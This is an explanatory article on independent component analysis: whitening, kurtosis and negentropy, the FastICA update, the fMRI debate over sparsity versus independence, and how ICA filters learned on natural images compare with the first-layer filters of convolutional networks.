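# Independent component analysis as a simplified model of feature learning in deep networks

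## What independent component analysis is and why it is compared with deep networks

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for splitting data into parts that vary independently. Researchers in signal processing and neural networks developed it in the 1980s and 1990s for problems such as recovering two voices from two microphones that each pick up both speakers. The method is linear, so each part it extracts is a weighted sum of the measurements. It is also unsupervised, so it needs no labels or target outputs.

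Independent component analysis (ICA) is compared with deep networks because, when run on small patches of photographs, it finds patterns that look much like those in the first layer of a deep neural network trained to classify photographs. How the network learns its patterns is still poorly understood, but ICA is simple enough to prove theorems about. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) therefore propose ICA as a "simplified, yet principled model" of how networks learn from data.

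### Features and filters

A deep network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. Training adjusts the weights so that the final output is right more often. The weights start out random, so at first the network isn't tuned to any particular feature. A feature is a direction or function of the input that the network learns to respond to.

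The standard example comes from convolutional networks, image classifiers whose first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. In AlexNet, a well-known convolutional network from 2012, the first-layer filters resemble Gabor filters after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A Gabor filter is a pattern of a few light and dark stripes that share one orientation and width and fade out within a small region. It responds strongly to an edge or texture that matches it and weakly to most other things. The training objective measures only classification error, and no term in it rewards stripes or small regions. ICA might help explain why these patterns appear anyway.

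### Projections, covariance and whitening

To apply a filter w to a patch x, the network multiplies each pixel by the matching weight and adds up the products. The sum is called a projection, s = w·x. For a patch of three pixels with brightness 5, 1 and 2, the filter (1, −1, 0) gives 5 − 1 + 0 = 4, the difference in brightness between the first two pixels. On a uniform patch, the same filter gives zero. Real patches are larger (64 × 64 pixels make a vector of 4,096 entries), but the arithmetic is the same. ICA depends on the shape of the distribution of s over many patches.

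The covariance of two fluctuating numbers, x₁ and x₂, is the average product of their deviations from their means. If the pair takes the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, the covariance is 1. If it instead takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often, every product is zero, so the covariance is zero and the numbers are uncorrelated. But they are not independent, because, as Hyvärinen (2013) points out in *Independent component analysis*, if the first number is −1 then the second has to be 0. The dependence shows up in the squares. The average of x₁²x₂² is 0, whereas independence would require it to equal the product of the averages of x₁² and x₂², which is ½ × ½ = ¼.

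Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the entries of the data uncorrelated and gives each one variance one. If two uncorrelated entries have variances 4 and 25, dividing the first by 2 and the second by 5 whitens them. If the entries are correlated, the data must first be rotated onto axes along which they are uncorrelated. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these axes, which are the orthogonal directions of greatest variance. After whitening, the projection onto any vector of length one has variance one, and projections onto perpendicular vectors are uncorrelated. The four points above have variance ½ in every direction, so multiplying them by √2 is enough. Whitened data stay white under any further rotation, so variance and covariance can no longer distinguish one direction from another.

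### Cumulants and excess kurtosis

The structure that remains in whitened data is in its higher-order statistics, which are dependences among three or more entries (counting repeats, as in x₁²x₂²) that means and covariances do not determine. A Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, has no such dependences because means and covariances describe it completely. Jointly Gaussian numbers are independent exactly when they are uncorrelated.

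Higher-order cumulants measure the statistical structure that the mean and covariance do not capture. A cumulant is a statistic of a given order with the lower-order contributions removed, so for a Gaussian every cumulant above order two is zero. For a random variable s with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is E[s⁴] − 3(E[s²])², where E is the average. Dividing it by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis.

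A coin flip s that equals +1 or −1 has s² = s⁴ = 1, so its excess kurtosis is 1 − 3 = −2, the lowest value any distribution can have. A uniform distribution has −1.2, and the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, has +3. People often use excess kurtosis to measure how heavy the tails are, which works for these distributions but not in general. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives counterexamples in both directions and also shows that a distribution with zero excess kurtosis need not be Gaussian. For example, a variable that equals √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, and 0 otherwise, has zero excess kurtosis but takes only three values.

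### Unmixing independent sources

ICA models the data as x = As, where the entries of s are independent, unobserved sources and A is an unknown mixing matrix. If two people speak near two microphones, s₁ and s₂ are the voices, x₁ and x₂ are the recordings, and the four entries of A depend on the distances between the people and the microphones. The goal is to estimate both A and s from x alone. The basic theory assumes that A is square and invertible, so s = Wx, where W is the inverse of A. Each row of W is a filter whose dot product with x gives one source.

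Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, work through a case with two sources spread evenly between −√3 and √3 and the mixtures x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂. On a scatter plot the sources fill a square and the mixtures fill a parallelogram. The mixtures are dependent because when x₁ reaches its maximum of about 8.7, both sources must be at theirs, and x₂ can only be about 5.2. Whitening turns the parallelogram into a tilted square, which leaves one unknown angle instead of four unknown coefficients. In n dimensions whitening cuts the unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2, a little under half, and finding those takes higher-order statistics.

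The central limit theorem suggests a way to recover the sources. Under certain conditions, the sum of many independent random numbers tends towards a Gaussian distribution. A mixture is a sum of independent sources, so it should look more Gaussian than they do, and one can recover a source by searching for the projection that looks least Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja rightly call this reasoning heuristic, since the theorem concerns sums of many terms and a mixture may have only two.

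For kurtosis there is an exact version. Fourth cumulants of independent numbers add up. If the sources have variance one and the weights satisfy z₁² + … + zₙ² = 1, then

kurt(z₁s₁ + … + zₙsₙ) = z₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + … + zₙ⁴ kurt(sₙ).

A weight below one shrinks more when raised to the fourth power than when squared, so spreading the weight over several sources brings the excess kurtosis closer to zero. An equal mixture of ten coin flips has an excess kurtosis of only −0.2. Forré proves that the absolute value of the kurtosis is largest exactly when all the weight is on a single source whose absolute kurtosis is at least as large as any other's.

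The four points are a small instance. After whitening they are the mixtures x₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and x₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 of two coin flips. Their projection onto the horizontal axis takes the values √2, −√2, 0 and 0, with excess kurtosis −1. Turn the axis by 45 degrees and the projection becomes ±1, a bare coin flip, with excess kurtosis −2. The search for the least Gaussian angle has recovered a source, although the variance was one at every angle along the way. (Practical algorithms often replace kurtosis with a measure less sensitive to outliers.)

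Independent component analysis cannot separate Gaussian sources from one another. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so no amount of data can reveal how it has been rotated. A single Gaussian source is not a problem, because once the method has found all the others, only one perpendicular direction is left. In *Source Separation*, Jutten and Babaie-Zadeh state Pierre Comon's theorem that if at most one source is Gaussian, any linear transformation of the mixtures whose outputs are independent must return the original sources, up to their order and scale.

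No method can determine the scale, sign or order of the sources from the data alone. In Hyvärinen and Oja's example, s₁ enters the data through the column (2, 2) of the mixing matrix. Doubling s₁ and halving the column to (1, 1) leaves the data unchanged, and so does flipping the sign of both. The order of the sources is also arbitrary. The usual convention of giving every source variance one fixes the scale but not the sign or order. Anyone who compares ICA filters with network filters therefore has to pair them by shape rather than by number, and swapping light and dark in an ICA filter gives an equally good solution.

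Photographs may not be sums of independent sources. Hyvärinen and Oja note that even when the data do not fit this model, the same procedure still finds the directions with the least Gaussian projections, which statisticians had already been looking for under the name of projection pursuit. Ricci and colleagues define ICA in this looser way, as a search for the unit vector w that makes the distribution of w·x least Gaussian, and the comparison with networks has to use this definition. Under it, the result is not guaranteed to reveal anything about how the data arose. In *Preface to ICA*, Sejnowski admitted in 1998 that the field could not adequately explain why ICA so often reached nearly the same solutions on signals that did not come from independent sources.

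### Where the method came from

ICA developed partly within neural network research. Jutten and Comon (2010), in *Introduction*, date the first formulation of the unmixing problem to 1984. Sejnowski starts his account with a 1986 meeting in Snowbird, Utah, where Jeanny Hérault and Christian Jutten presented a small recurrent network that separated two mixed signals. They assumed only that the sources were independent, and the need for non-Gaussian sources became clear later.

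*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) stated the problem in its general form, as finding the linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between the outputs. Comon presented this as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only up to second order. In 1995 Tony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski published an algorithm that maximises the entropy of a network's outputs. *A Fast Fixed-Point Algorithm for Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 1997) introduced the algorithm known as FastICA, which became the most popular ICA algorithm in practice. It is one of two algorithms that Ricci and colleagues analyse to determine how much data they need.

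### The argument from ICA to deep networks

The case for treating ICA as a model of feature learning runs through four premises, each of which leans on the one before.

1. ICA and trained networks find similar filters.
2. They do so because both are drawn to non-Gaussian directions of the input.
3. The difficulty of ICA therefore tells us about the difficulty of feature learning in networks.
4. The lesson reaches beyond the first layer and beyond images.

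Ricci and colleagues state the first premise outright, and it motivates their work. They present the second more cautiously, as an inference from the similarity. They also support it with evidence from training. In three networks, the excess kurtosis of the first-layer projections rose sharply at about the time Gabor filters formed. This timing is consistent with the second premise but does not establish it, because the networks were minimising classification error, and non-Gaussian projections could be a by-product of whatever helps to tell the classes apart.

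The comparison depends most on the third premise. Ricci and colleagues prove results about how many examples an algorithm needs to find one non-Gaussian direction hidden in synthetic data, and they present these results as a quantitative theory of feature learning. Besides FastICA, they study stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights from one example or a small batch at a time, because it is used to train deep networks. But the SGD in their theorems adjusts a single vector w to make its projections less Gaussian, with no labels and no later layers. They don't derive a sample count for an actual network, so their programme assumes that the results are relevant to deep networks, and a reader can accept every theorem while doubting that assumption.

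The fourth premise goes beyond what Ricci and colleagues claim. They open with deep networks and non-Gaussian inputs in general, but their conclusion claims a resemblance only to the filters in the early layers of convolutional networks. All their experiments on real data use ImageNet, and even for images they leave data with several non-Gaussian directions to future work. Extending the analogy to text, or to the middle layers of a language model, requires separate evidence.

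## Contrast functions: variance, kurtosis and the alternatives

To find the least Gaussian projection, ICA algorithms apply a function G, called the contrast function, to every projection s = w·x and average the results over the data. They look for the unit vector w that maximises or minimises this average, E[G(s)]. Different contrast functions can lead to different choices of w, and on whitened data some give the same average for every w.

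### Variance and kurtosis

When G(s) = s², the average is the variance of the projection. This variance equals wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the data. The unit vector w that maximises it is the leading eigenvector of C, which is the first principal component. Ricci and colleagues therefore write PCA and ICA as the same optimisation with different choices of G.

Whitening turns C into the identity matrix, so wᵀCw is the squared length of w, which is 1 for every unit vector, and PCA can no longer distinguish between directions. Every quadratic function has the same limitation, because as² + bs + c averages to a + c in every direction. With whitened data, only a non-quadratic G can have an average that depends on the direction.

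Two independent Laplace sources, each with variance one and excess kurtosis 3, show the difference. Their projection at angle θ is s = s₁cosθ + s₂sinθ. Its excess kurtosis is 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), by the addition rule for fourth cumulants.

| Angle θ | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (source 1) | 1 | 3 |
| 15° | 1 | 2.63 |
| 30° | 1 | 1.88 |
| 45° (equal mixture) | 1 | 1.5 |

Past 45 degrees the kurtosis rises again and reaches 3 at 90 degrees, the direction of the second source. With 100 such sources, a random direction has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.09 on average, so a search that starts at random has little signal to guide it.

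### Negentropy and mutual information

Kurtosis captures one aspect of a distribution's shape. Negentropy takes the whole distribution into account. It builds on differential entropy, H(y) = −∫ f(y) log f(y) dy, where f is the probability density of y. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, and the negentropy of y is the amount by which y falls short:

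J(y) = H(y_gauss) − H(y),

where y_gauss is a Gaussian variable with the same variance as y. Negentropy is zero for a Gaussian and positive for everything else, whereas some non-Gaussian distributions have zero excess kurtosis.

Negentropy and kurtosis can give different answers about which of two distributions is less Gaussian. At variance one, and with natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.419 for a Gaussian, 1.347 for a Laplace distribution and 1.242 for a uniform one. The negentropy is therefore 0.072 for the Laplace and 0.176 for the uniform, which makes the uniform less Gaussian by this measure. But its excess kurtosis of −1.2 is smaller in magnitude than the Laplace distribution's 3.

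Negentropy has an exact connection to independence, through mutual information. The mutual information of y₁, …, yₙ is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Hyvärinen and Oja derive the connection for whitened data, and for a rotation y = Wx the argument is short. A rotation does not stretch or compress space, so the joint entropy stays the same. Each yᵢ keeps variance one, so its entropy is 1.419 − J(yᵢ). Substituting gives

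I(y₁, …, yₙ) = constant − [J(y₁) + … + J(yₙ)].

The rotation that maximizes total negentropy therefore minimizes mutual information. For the two Laplace sources, the total is 0.145 and the mutual information is zero when the axes lie on the sources. At 45 degrees, each projection has a negentropy of 0.024, so the total falls to 0.048 and the mutual information rises to the difference, 0.097.

This result applies only to the total over a complete set of perpendicular directions, while many ICA algorithms find one direction at a time. It also guarantees only the least dependent rotation, which may still leave a lot of dependence if the data do not come from independent sources.

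### Log cosh, the exponential and outliers

Calculating negentropy requires the density of every candidate projection, which is hard to estimate. An older approximation uses only moments: E[y³]²/12 + kurt(y)²/48. It gives 0.188 for the Laplace distribution, where the true value is 0.072, and 0.030 for the uniform, where the true value is 0.176, so it ranks the two distributions in the wrong order.

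Hyvärinen and Oja recommend a different approximation, proportional to (E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])², where ν is a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance one. Almost any non-quadratic G will do. With G(s) = s⁴ the expression reduces to the squared excess kurtosis. They suggest two alternatives:

- G(s) = (1/a) log cosh(as), with a between 1 and 2. For a = 1 it behaves like s²/2 near zero and grows only like |s| further out.
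- G(s) = −exp(−s²/2), which levels off, so that values of 5 and 50 count almost the same.

They are preferred for their robustness. Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, had already shown that almost any error function can provide a contrast, including functions that resist outliers. The table below gives the average of each contrast for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution, each with variance one, and the amount that a single value of 10 contributes to the average over 1,000 samples.

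| Contrast | Gaussian average | Laplace average | Contribution of one value of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s⁴ | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| log cosh s | 0.375 | 0.338 | 0.0093 |
| −exp(−s²/2) | −0.707 | −0.758 | −2 × 10⁻²⁵ |

The contrasts have different scales, so the outlier's effect on each should be compared with the gap between that contrast's Gaussian and Laplace averages. For s⁴ the gap is 3, and the single outlier adds more than three times that. For log cosh the outlier adds about a quarter of the gap, and for the exponential it adds almost nothing. A Gaussian sample with this outlier has an estimated excess kurtosis of about 7.7, even after rescaling to variance one, so an algorithm that maximises kurtosis could prefer the outlier's direction to a Laplace source.

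The alternatives also detect some non-Gaussian distributions that kurtosis misses. The three-valued variable from the previous section (√3, −√3 or 0) has zero excess kurtosis, as a Gaussian does, but its exponential contrast averages −0.741, compared with −0.707 for a Gaussian.

### Sign and skewness

Whether to maximise or minimise a contrast function depends on the function and the source. A Laplace source has a higher average of s⁴ than a Gaussian one, but lower averages of log cosh s and −exp(−s²/2). For a uniform source, all three differences are reversed.

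Data can also contain sources with positive excess kurtosis alongside sources with negative excess kurtosis. If s₁ is Laplace and s₂ is uniform, the excess kurtosis at angle θ is 3cos⁴θ − 1.2sin⁴θ. It falls from 3 at the Laplace source to −1.2 at the uniform source, passing through zero at about 51.5 degrees. Maximising kurtosis would therefore find only the Laplace source. The absolute value of the kurtosis, or its square, which is used in the approximation to negentropy, has a local maximum at each source.

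Squaring does not help detect skewness, which is measured by the third cumulant E[s³]. All the contrasts above are even functions, G(−s) = G(s), so their averages depend on the size of the projections but not their sign. Consider a variable that equals 1.93 with probability 0.21 and −0.52 otherwise. Up to rounding, it has mean zero, variance one and zero excess kurtosis, but its third cumulant is 1.41. The contrast s⁴ cannot distinguish it from a Gaussian, although s³ easily could. The average of log cosh differs slightly (0.367, against 0.375 for a Gaussian) because of statistics of order six and above.

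FastICA finds structure in photographs with less data than the theory suggests. Photographs have non-zero third cumulants, so skewness was a candidate explanation. Ricci and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with a hidden direction that had a non-zero third cumulant and a zero fourth cumulant. FastICA picked up no signal from that direction, so skewness is an unlikely explanation for the result on photographs.

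### The FastICA update

FastICA looks for a unit vector w at which E[G(w·x)] stops changing as w turns. The derivative of G is g, and the derivative of g is g′. Hyvärinen and Oja derive the update in four steps.

1. At an optimum on the unit sphere, the gradient must point along w itself, so E[x g(w·x)] − βw = 0 for some number β.
2. Newton's method solves such an equation by dividing the left-hand side by its own rate of change, which here is the matrix E[xxᵀg′(w·x)] − βI, where I is the identity matrix.
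3. Inverting that matrix at every step would be slow. FastICA replaces E[xxᵀg′(w·x)] with E[xxᵀ]E[g′(w·x)], as if the two factors were uncorrelated. Whitening makes E[xxᵀ] the identity, so the matrix shrinks to the single number E[g′(w·x)] − β.
4. The Newton step is now w − (E[x g(w·x)] − βw)/(E[g′(w·x)] − β). Multiplying by β − E[g′(w·x)] changes only the length and perhaps the sign of the result, and it cancels every term in β.

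What remains is

w_new = E[x g(w·x)] − E[g′(w·x)] w,

which the algorithm rescales to length one and repeats until w and w_new lie along the same line. There is no step size to tune. To find further directions, one can run the same iteration again and, after every step, subtract the components along the vectors already found.

The first term is the gradient, an average of the data points in which each point has a weight g(s) that depends on its projection. The second term subtracts a multiple of the current w. On Gaussian data it exactly cancels the first term, so on other data only the contribution of non-Gaussian structure remains.

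For kurtosis, G(s) = s⁴/4, so g(s) = s³ and the update is E[x s³] − 3w. Suppose w currently puts weight zᵢ on source i. The first term gives that source a new weight of 3zᵢ + kurt(sᵢ)zᵢ³, and subtracting 3zᵢ leaves kurt(sᵢ)zᵢ³. Each step therefore cubes the weights, which quickly makes the largest one dominate. With the two Laplace sources and a start 30 degrees away from the nearer one, the angle shrinks to 10.9 degrees, then 0.4, then 0.00002. With the first term alone, the angle shrinks to 22.4 degrees, then 14.3, then 7.9. If the kurtosis is negative, w flips sign at every step but stays on the same line, so we do not need to know in advance whether to maximise or minimise.

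The second term matters even more in high dimensions. Ricci and colleagues analyse the first step on data that are Gaussian in every direction except one, starting from a random w and assuming unlimited data. The full update aligns w almost perfectly with the hidden direction in a single step. With the gradient term alone, the alignment stays at the level of a random guess, because that term points almost entirely along w.

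Theorists often replace s⁴ − 3 with the fourth Hermite polynomial, h₄(s) = s⁴ − 6s² + 3. On whitened data the average of s² is 1, so both functions have the same average, but their values at individual points differ. At s = 0 they are −3 and 3, and at s = 2 they are 13 and −5. FastICA's update is the same with either function, but stochastic gradient descent uses one example or a small batch at a time, so its individual steps change, which can affect how much data it needs.

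### Does the least Gaussian direction give an independent source?

If the data are a mixture of independent sources, the least Gaussian projections recover those sources. On other data, the least Gaussian projections may not be independent. In the extreme case of a uniform disc, every projection is equally non-Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of −1, and no two perpendicular projections are independent.

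The question led to a dispute over brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels, and researchers use ICA to split the recordings into maps of activity. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, argued that the two most popular algorithms, FastICA and Infomax, succeed because the maps are sparse, meaning that few voxels are active in each. (Infomax is Bell and Sejnowski's 1995 algorithm.)

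Daubechies and colleagues tested both algorithms on two simulated maps of 100 × 100 pixels. Each map had a rectangular box of active pixels, with values centred on 2, against a background centred on −1. The boxes covered 15% and 20% of the picture, so the maps were independent when the overlap covered 3%, the product of the two. In one version, both algorithms failed to separate these independent maps but succeeded when the boxes did not overlap, which made the maps dependent. With boxes covering 4% and 5%, the algorithms succeeded at every degree of overlap.

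They also scanned three people who watched two flashing wedges, each covering a third of a disc. An overlap of 40 degrees made the wedges independent within the disc, but the algorithms did not recover the brain's responses noticeably better at that overlap than at others. Recovery usually improved when the analysis included more of the surrounding brain, which made the active regions a smaller share of the analyzed area.

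Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that the simulations had changed more than sparsity. In ICA, a source is the entire map, including the background, so changing the size of the box changes the distribution of the source. At the medium and large sizes, the source's excess kurtosis happened to be close to zero. FastICA used kurtosis as its contrast, so it had almost nothing to optimise.

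To test this, they drew independent sources with the same distributions, mixed them with random matrices and measured the separation error on a scale from 0 to 1, where values below 0.1 are good. They added a very large box, chosen to maximise kurtosis, and ICA-EBM, an algorithm that can adapt to different source distributions. They also ran Infomax in two settings, one for heavy-tailed sources and one for flat or two-peaked sources.

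| Box size | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax (heavy-tailed) | Infomax (flat) | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

FastICA's error varies with the sources' kurtosis. It does best on the very large boxes, which are the least sparse by the definition Daubechies and colleagues used for their boxes. Infomax works only when its setting suits the sources, as expected from Hyvärinen and Oja's warning that methods of its type give completely wrong results when they assume the wrong kind of source. ICA-EBM separates the sources in all four cases, which shows that they were recoverable.

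This explanation of why the algorithms failed on independent maps is convincing, but it leaves some questions open. When a very large box fills most of the picture, the background becomes the rare part, so one could call that map sparse too. Calhoun and colleagues themselves note that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero. Kurtosis alone also does not explain why both algorithms could separate the boxes that did not overlap. Moving a box does not change the distribution of values in its map, so the sources had the same kurtosis as in the case that failed. The new simulations used only independent sources, so they could not address this. The wedge experiment is also ambiguous, because adding inactive voxels makes activity rarer but probably makes the distribution of values more heavy-tailed as well.

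Another example from Daubechies and colleagues shows how dependence can help the search. Each data point combines two directions, a and b. A coin flip decides which direction's coefficient is drawn from a wide Gaussian, and the other's is drawn from a Gaussian ten times narrower. FastICA and Infomax both find a and b. Daubechies and colleagues took this as evidence for sparsity, arguing that ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources. Calhoun and colleagues pointed out that the sources are not Gaussian, because across the whole data set each coefficient is a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian. In their simulation, the two sources had excess kurtosis of 3.1 and 3.5.

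The two sources are not independent, because whenever one coefficient is likely to be large, the other is likely to be small. A projection at 45 degrees to both sources always adds one wide and one narrow Gaussian variable, so the result is exactly Gaussian. If the sources were independent and had the same kurtosis as these, the projection would keep half of that kurtosis. The dependence therefore makes a and b stand out more from the directions between them, and ICA correctly finds the least dependent pair of axes, even though no pair is independent.

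*Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) proves that pairwise mean independence, a weaker condition than full independence, is generally enough to determine the mixing matrix, up to the order and scale of the sources. It requires only that knowing one source does not change the expected value of another. The size of one source may still depend on the size of another, as in the example with a and b. If the condition fails for even one pair, the matrix in general can no longer be identified from the cumulants of any given order.

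"Generally" excludes some simple cases. For ordinary ICA, it is enough that at most one source is Gaussian. Under pairwise mean independence, the fourth cumulants identify the sources only if those cumulants are all different, so two sources with the same distribution may not be identifiable. The two coin flips from the previous section are an example. Their 45-degree mixtures are dependent, but knowing one mixture does not change the expected value of the other. Pairwise mean independence therefore holds for both the coin flips and their mixtures, whereas full independence holds only for the coin flips.

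When pairwise mean independence is enough to identify the sources, it can be a safer assumption than full independence. In simulations, Ribot and colleagues found that enforcing full independence can make the estimates worse, and that requiring only pairwise mean independence gave more stable results.

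## Filters learned from natural images by PCA, ICA and convolutional networks

On small patches of photographs, PCA maximizes variance and finds waves that stretch across the whole patch, while ICA maximizes non-Gaussianity and finds small oriented filters like those in AlexNet's first layer. This difference is the main reason to connect a network's filters with non-Gaussian structure.

### Why the principal components are waves

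In a large collection of small image patches, the covariance between two pixels depends on the distance and direction between them, but not on their position in the patch. This property is called translation invariance. It can fail for whole photographs, which often have sky at the top. *Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, 2009) proves that when this property holds, the principal components are sine waves.

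A row of eight pixels joined into a ring shows why. Suppose each pixel has variance 1, a covariance of 0.4 with each of its two neighbours and zero covariance with the rest. A principal component is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, so multiplying it by the matrix must return the same pattern at a different scale. In this example, the multiplication adds to each weight 0.4 times the sum of its neighbours. A filter with a single weight of 1 comes back as (0.4, 1, 0.4), which is a different pattern, so it is not a principal component. A sine wave keeps its shape, because

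sin(x + β) + sin(x − β) = 2 cos β sin x,

where β is the change in angle from one pixel to the next. The variance along the wave is 1 + 0.8 cos β. It is 1.8 for a uniform filter, 1.57 for a single wave around the ring and 0.2 for weights that alternate from pixel to pixel. For a general covariance c(z) at displacement z, the variance is the sum of c(z) cos(βz) over all displacements, and the same argument works in two dimensions.

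Real patches have borders, so their principal components are only approximately sine waves. In photographs, the variance of a wave falls roughly as one over the square of its frequency, so the smoothest patterns come first. Orientation also affects the order slightly. Hyvärinen and colleagues found that correlations were strongest between pixels on the same horizontal line, and their first principal component was consistently a smooth horizontal edge.

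One can build a localised filter by adding waves of different frequencies. But those waves have different variances, so the sum is not a principal component. Whitening gives the waves equal variance, so only higher-order statistics can then favour a localised filter over a wave.

### Edges and Fourier phases

The Fourier transform describes a row of pixels as a sum of waves, aₖ sin(kx + φₖ), where the amplitude aₖ is the strength of a wave and the phase φₖ determines where its crests fall. If the row is equally likely to start at any position, the covariance between two pixels a distance z apart is the sum of the terms ½aₖ² cos(kz), which does not depend on the phases. The covariances therefore contain the same information as the average squared amplitudes, known as the power spectrum. This is the Wiener–Khinchin theorem. Since PCA uses only the covariances, the filters it learns do not depend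 on phase.

Edges depend on the phases of an image's Fourier components. In a ring of 64 pixels, with 32 dark pixels followed by 32 bright ones, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the next gives projections that are zero everywhere except at the two edges, so they have an excess kurtosis of 29. These projections are the sum of 16 waves of equal amplitude that line up at the edges and cancel everywhere else. Giving each wave a random phase leaves every covariance the same but removes the edges. Over many random draws, the excess kurtosis is then about −0.09, which is almost Gaussian.

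Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Scenes are Edge Filters*, go further and equate higher-order statistics with the phase spectrum, which is slightly too strong. Patches of Gaussian noise whose contrast varies from patch to patch have random phases, yet every projection of them is heavy-tailed because it mixes wide and narrow Gaussians. After whitening, the excess kurtosis is the same in every direction, so it cannot favour an edge filter. Photographs also vary in contrast, so some of the kurtosis that ICA measures on them probably has nothing to do with edges.

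Several experiments show how much of a recognisable picture depends on phase. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) found that images rebuilt from their phases alone often looked like noisy versions of the originals with the fine detail emphasised. The image rebuilt from amplitudes alone was a small bright region on a dark background. *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, a 1981 review, adds that under some conditions, such as when a signal has finite length, phase alone is enough to reconstruct it up to a scale factor.

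In the best-known version, the experimenter combines the phases of one photograph with the amplitudes of another. Hyvärinen and colleagues did this with two natural scenes. Both hybrids looked more like the photograph that supplied the phases, although the effect was not very strong in one of them. They caution that the amplitudes of most photographs fall off with frequency in much the same way, so exchanging them changes little. *Amplitude swapping*, a software demonstration of the experiment, notes that the result can reverse for textures whose amplitudes are concentrated at a few frequencies.

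Phase swapping tests human perception. It makes premise 2 plausible, since a classifier also has to tell photographs apart and their average amplitudes are of little use for this. But a network receives the whole image, so it could also use amplitudes, which differ between, say, a brick wall and a lawn.

### Sparse coding and ICA on photographs

Researchers first obtained edge filters from photographs while trying to explain simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges and lines at a particular position and orientation. PCA had been a popular explanation, but Olshausen and Field (1996) showed that it does not produce a full set of such filters. The principal components of 8 × 8 patches of natural scenes were not localised.

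Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, a letter to *Nature* from the same year, replaced variance with sparseness. Their method describes each patch x as a sum of learned patterns, x ≈ Aa, in which most of the coefficients in a should be close to zero. It minimises

‖x − Aa‖² + λ[S(a₁) + S(a₂) + …],

where S is a penalty on active coefficients and λ balances sparseness against accuracy. The patterns that came out were small, oriented and similar to Gabor filters.

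Bell and Sejnowski asked whether statistical independence would give the same result. They took four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes, converted them to greyscale and cut out 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels. After whitening the patches, they trained a matrix W of 144 filters with the version of infomax for heavy-tailed sources, which passes each projection u through the logistic function y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The weights change in proportion to

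[I + (1 − 2y)uᵀ]W,

where u and y are now the vectors of all 144 projections and outputs. Training went through the data 30 times.

They compared the ICA filters with two other sets that whiten the same data: the principal components, rescaled to variance one, and the zero-phase whitening (ZCA) filters, which change each pixel as a function of its surroundings but keep the picture recognisable. All three sets satisfy WᵀW = C⁻¹, where C is the covariance matrix of the pixels, so no pairwise statistic can distinguish them.

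| Whitening method | Typical filter | Mean excess kurtosis of projections |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Wave across the whole patch | 3.74 |
| ZCA | Single pixel against its surroundings | 4.5 |
| ICA | Localised, usually oriented | 10.04 |

The high kurtosis in the last row is expected because this version of infomax favours heavy tails. The shape of the filters is more informative, since the objective has no term for position or orientation, and Bell and Sejnowski got similar results when they started from random weights or skipped the whitening. ICA also made the projections more nearly independent than PCA or ZCA did, though some dependence remains that no linear filter can remove.

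Bell and Sejnowski attribute the similarity between their infomax filters and those of Olshausen and Field to sparseness, which the two methods produce in different ways. Infomax learns exactly one filter per dimension and aims for independence. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding can learn more patterns than there are pixels, can ignore directions with little variance, and does not require the coefficients to be independent or even uncorrelated.

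Preprocessing affected the shapes of the learned features. Besides its filters, an ICA solution contains patterns, the columns of the mixing matrix A. On whitened data the two look the same. For the original pixels, Bell and Sejnowski's filters were localised, but their patterns looked like long edges with non-zero values all over the patch. When they ran the same algorithm on Olshausen's images, which he had whitened and smoothed, the patterns became localised Gabor patches of several sizes. Anyone comparing ICA with a network therefore has to specify whether they are using the filters or the patterns. The filters are the natural choice, because a network also applies its first-layer weights directly to the pixels.

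### Evidence from trained networks

Ricci and colleagues repeated the ICA experiment on ImageNet, a dataset used to train image classifiers. They cut out 100,000 patches of 64 × 64 pixels, kept the 600 leading principal components and ran SGD with the contrast function −exp(−s²/2). The resulting filters were localised and oriented, much like those from an AlexNet they had trained on ImageNet. The eight leading principal components of the same patches were extended waves.

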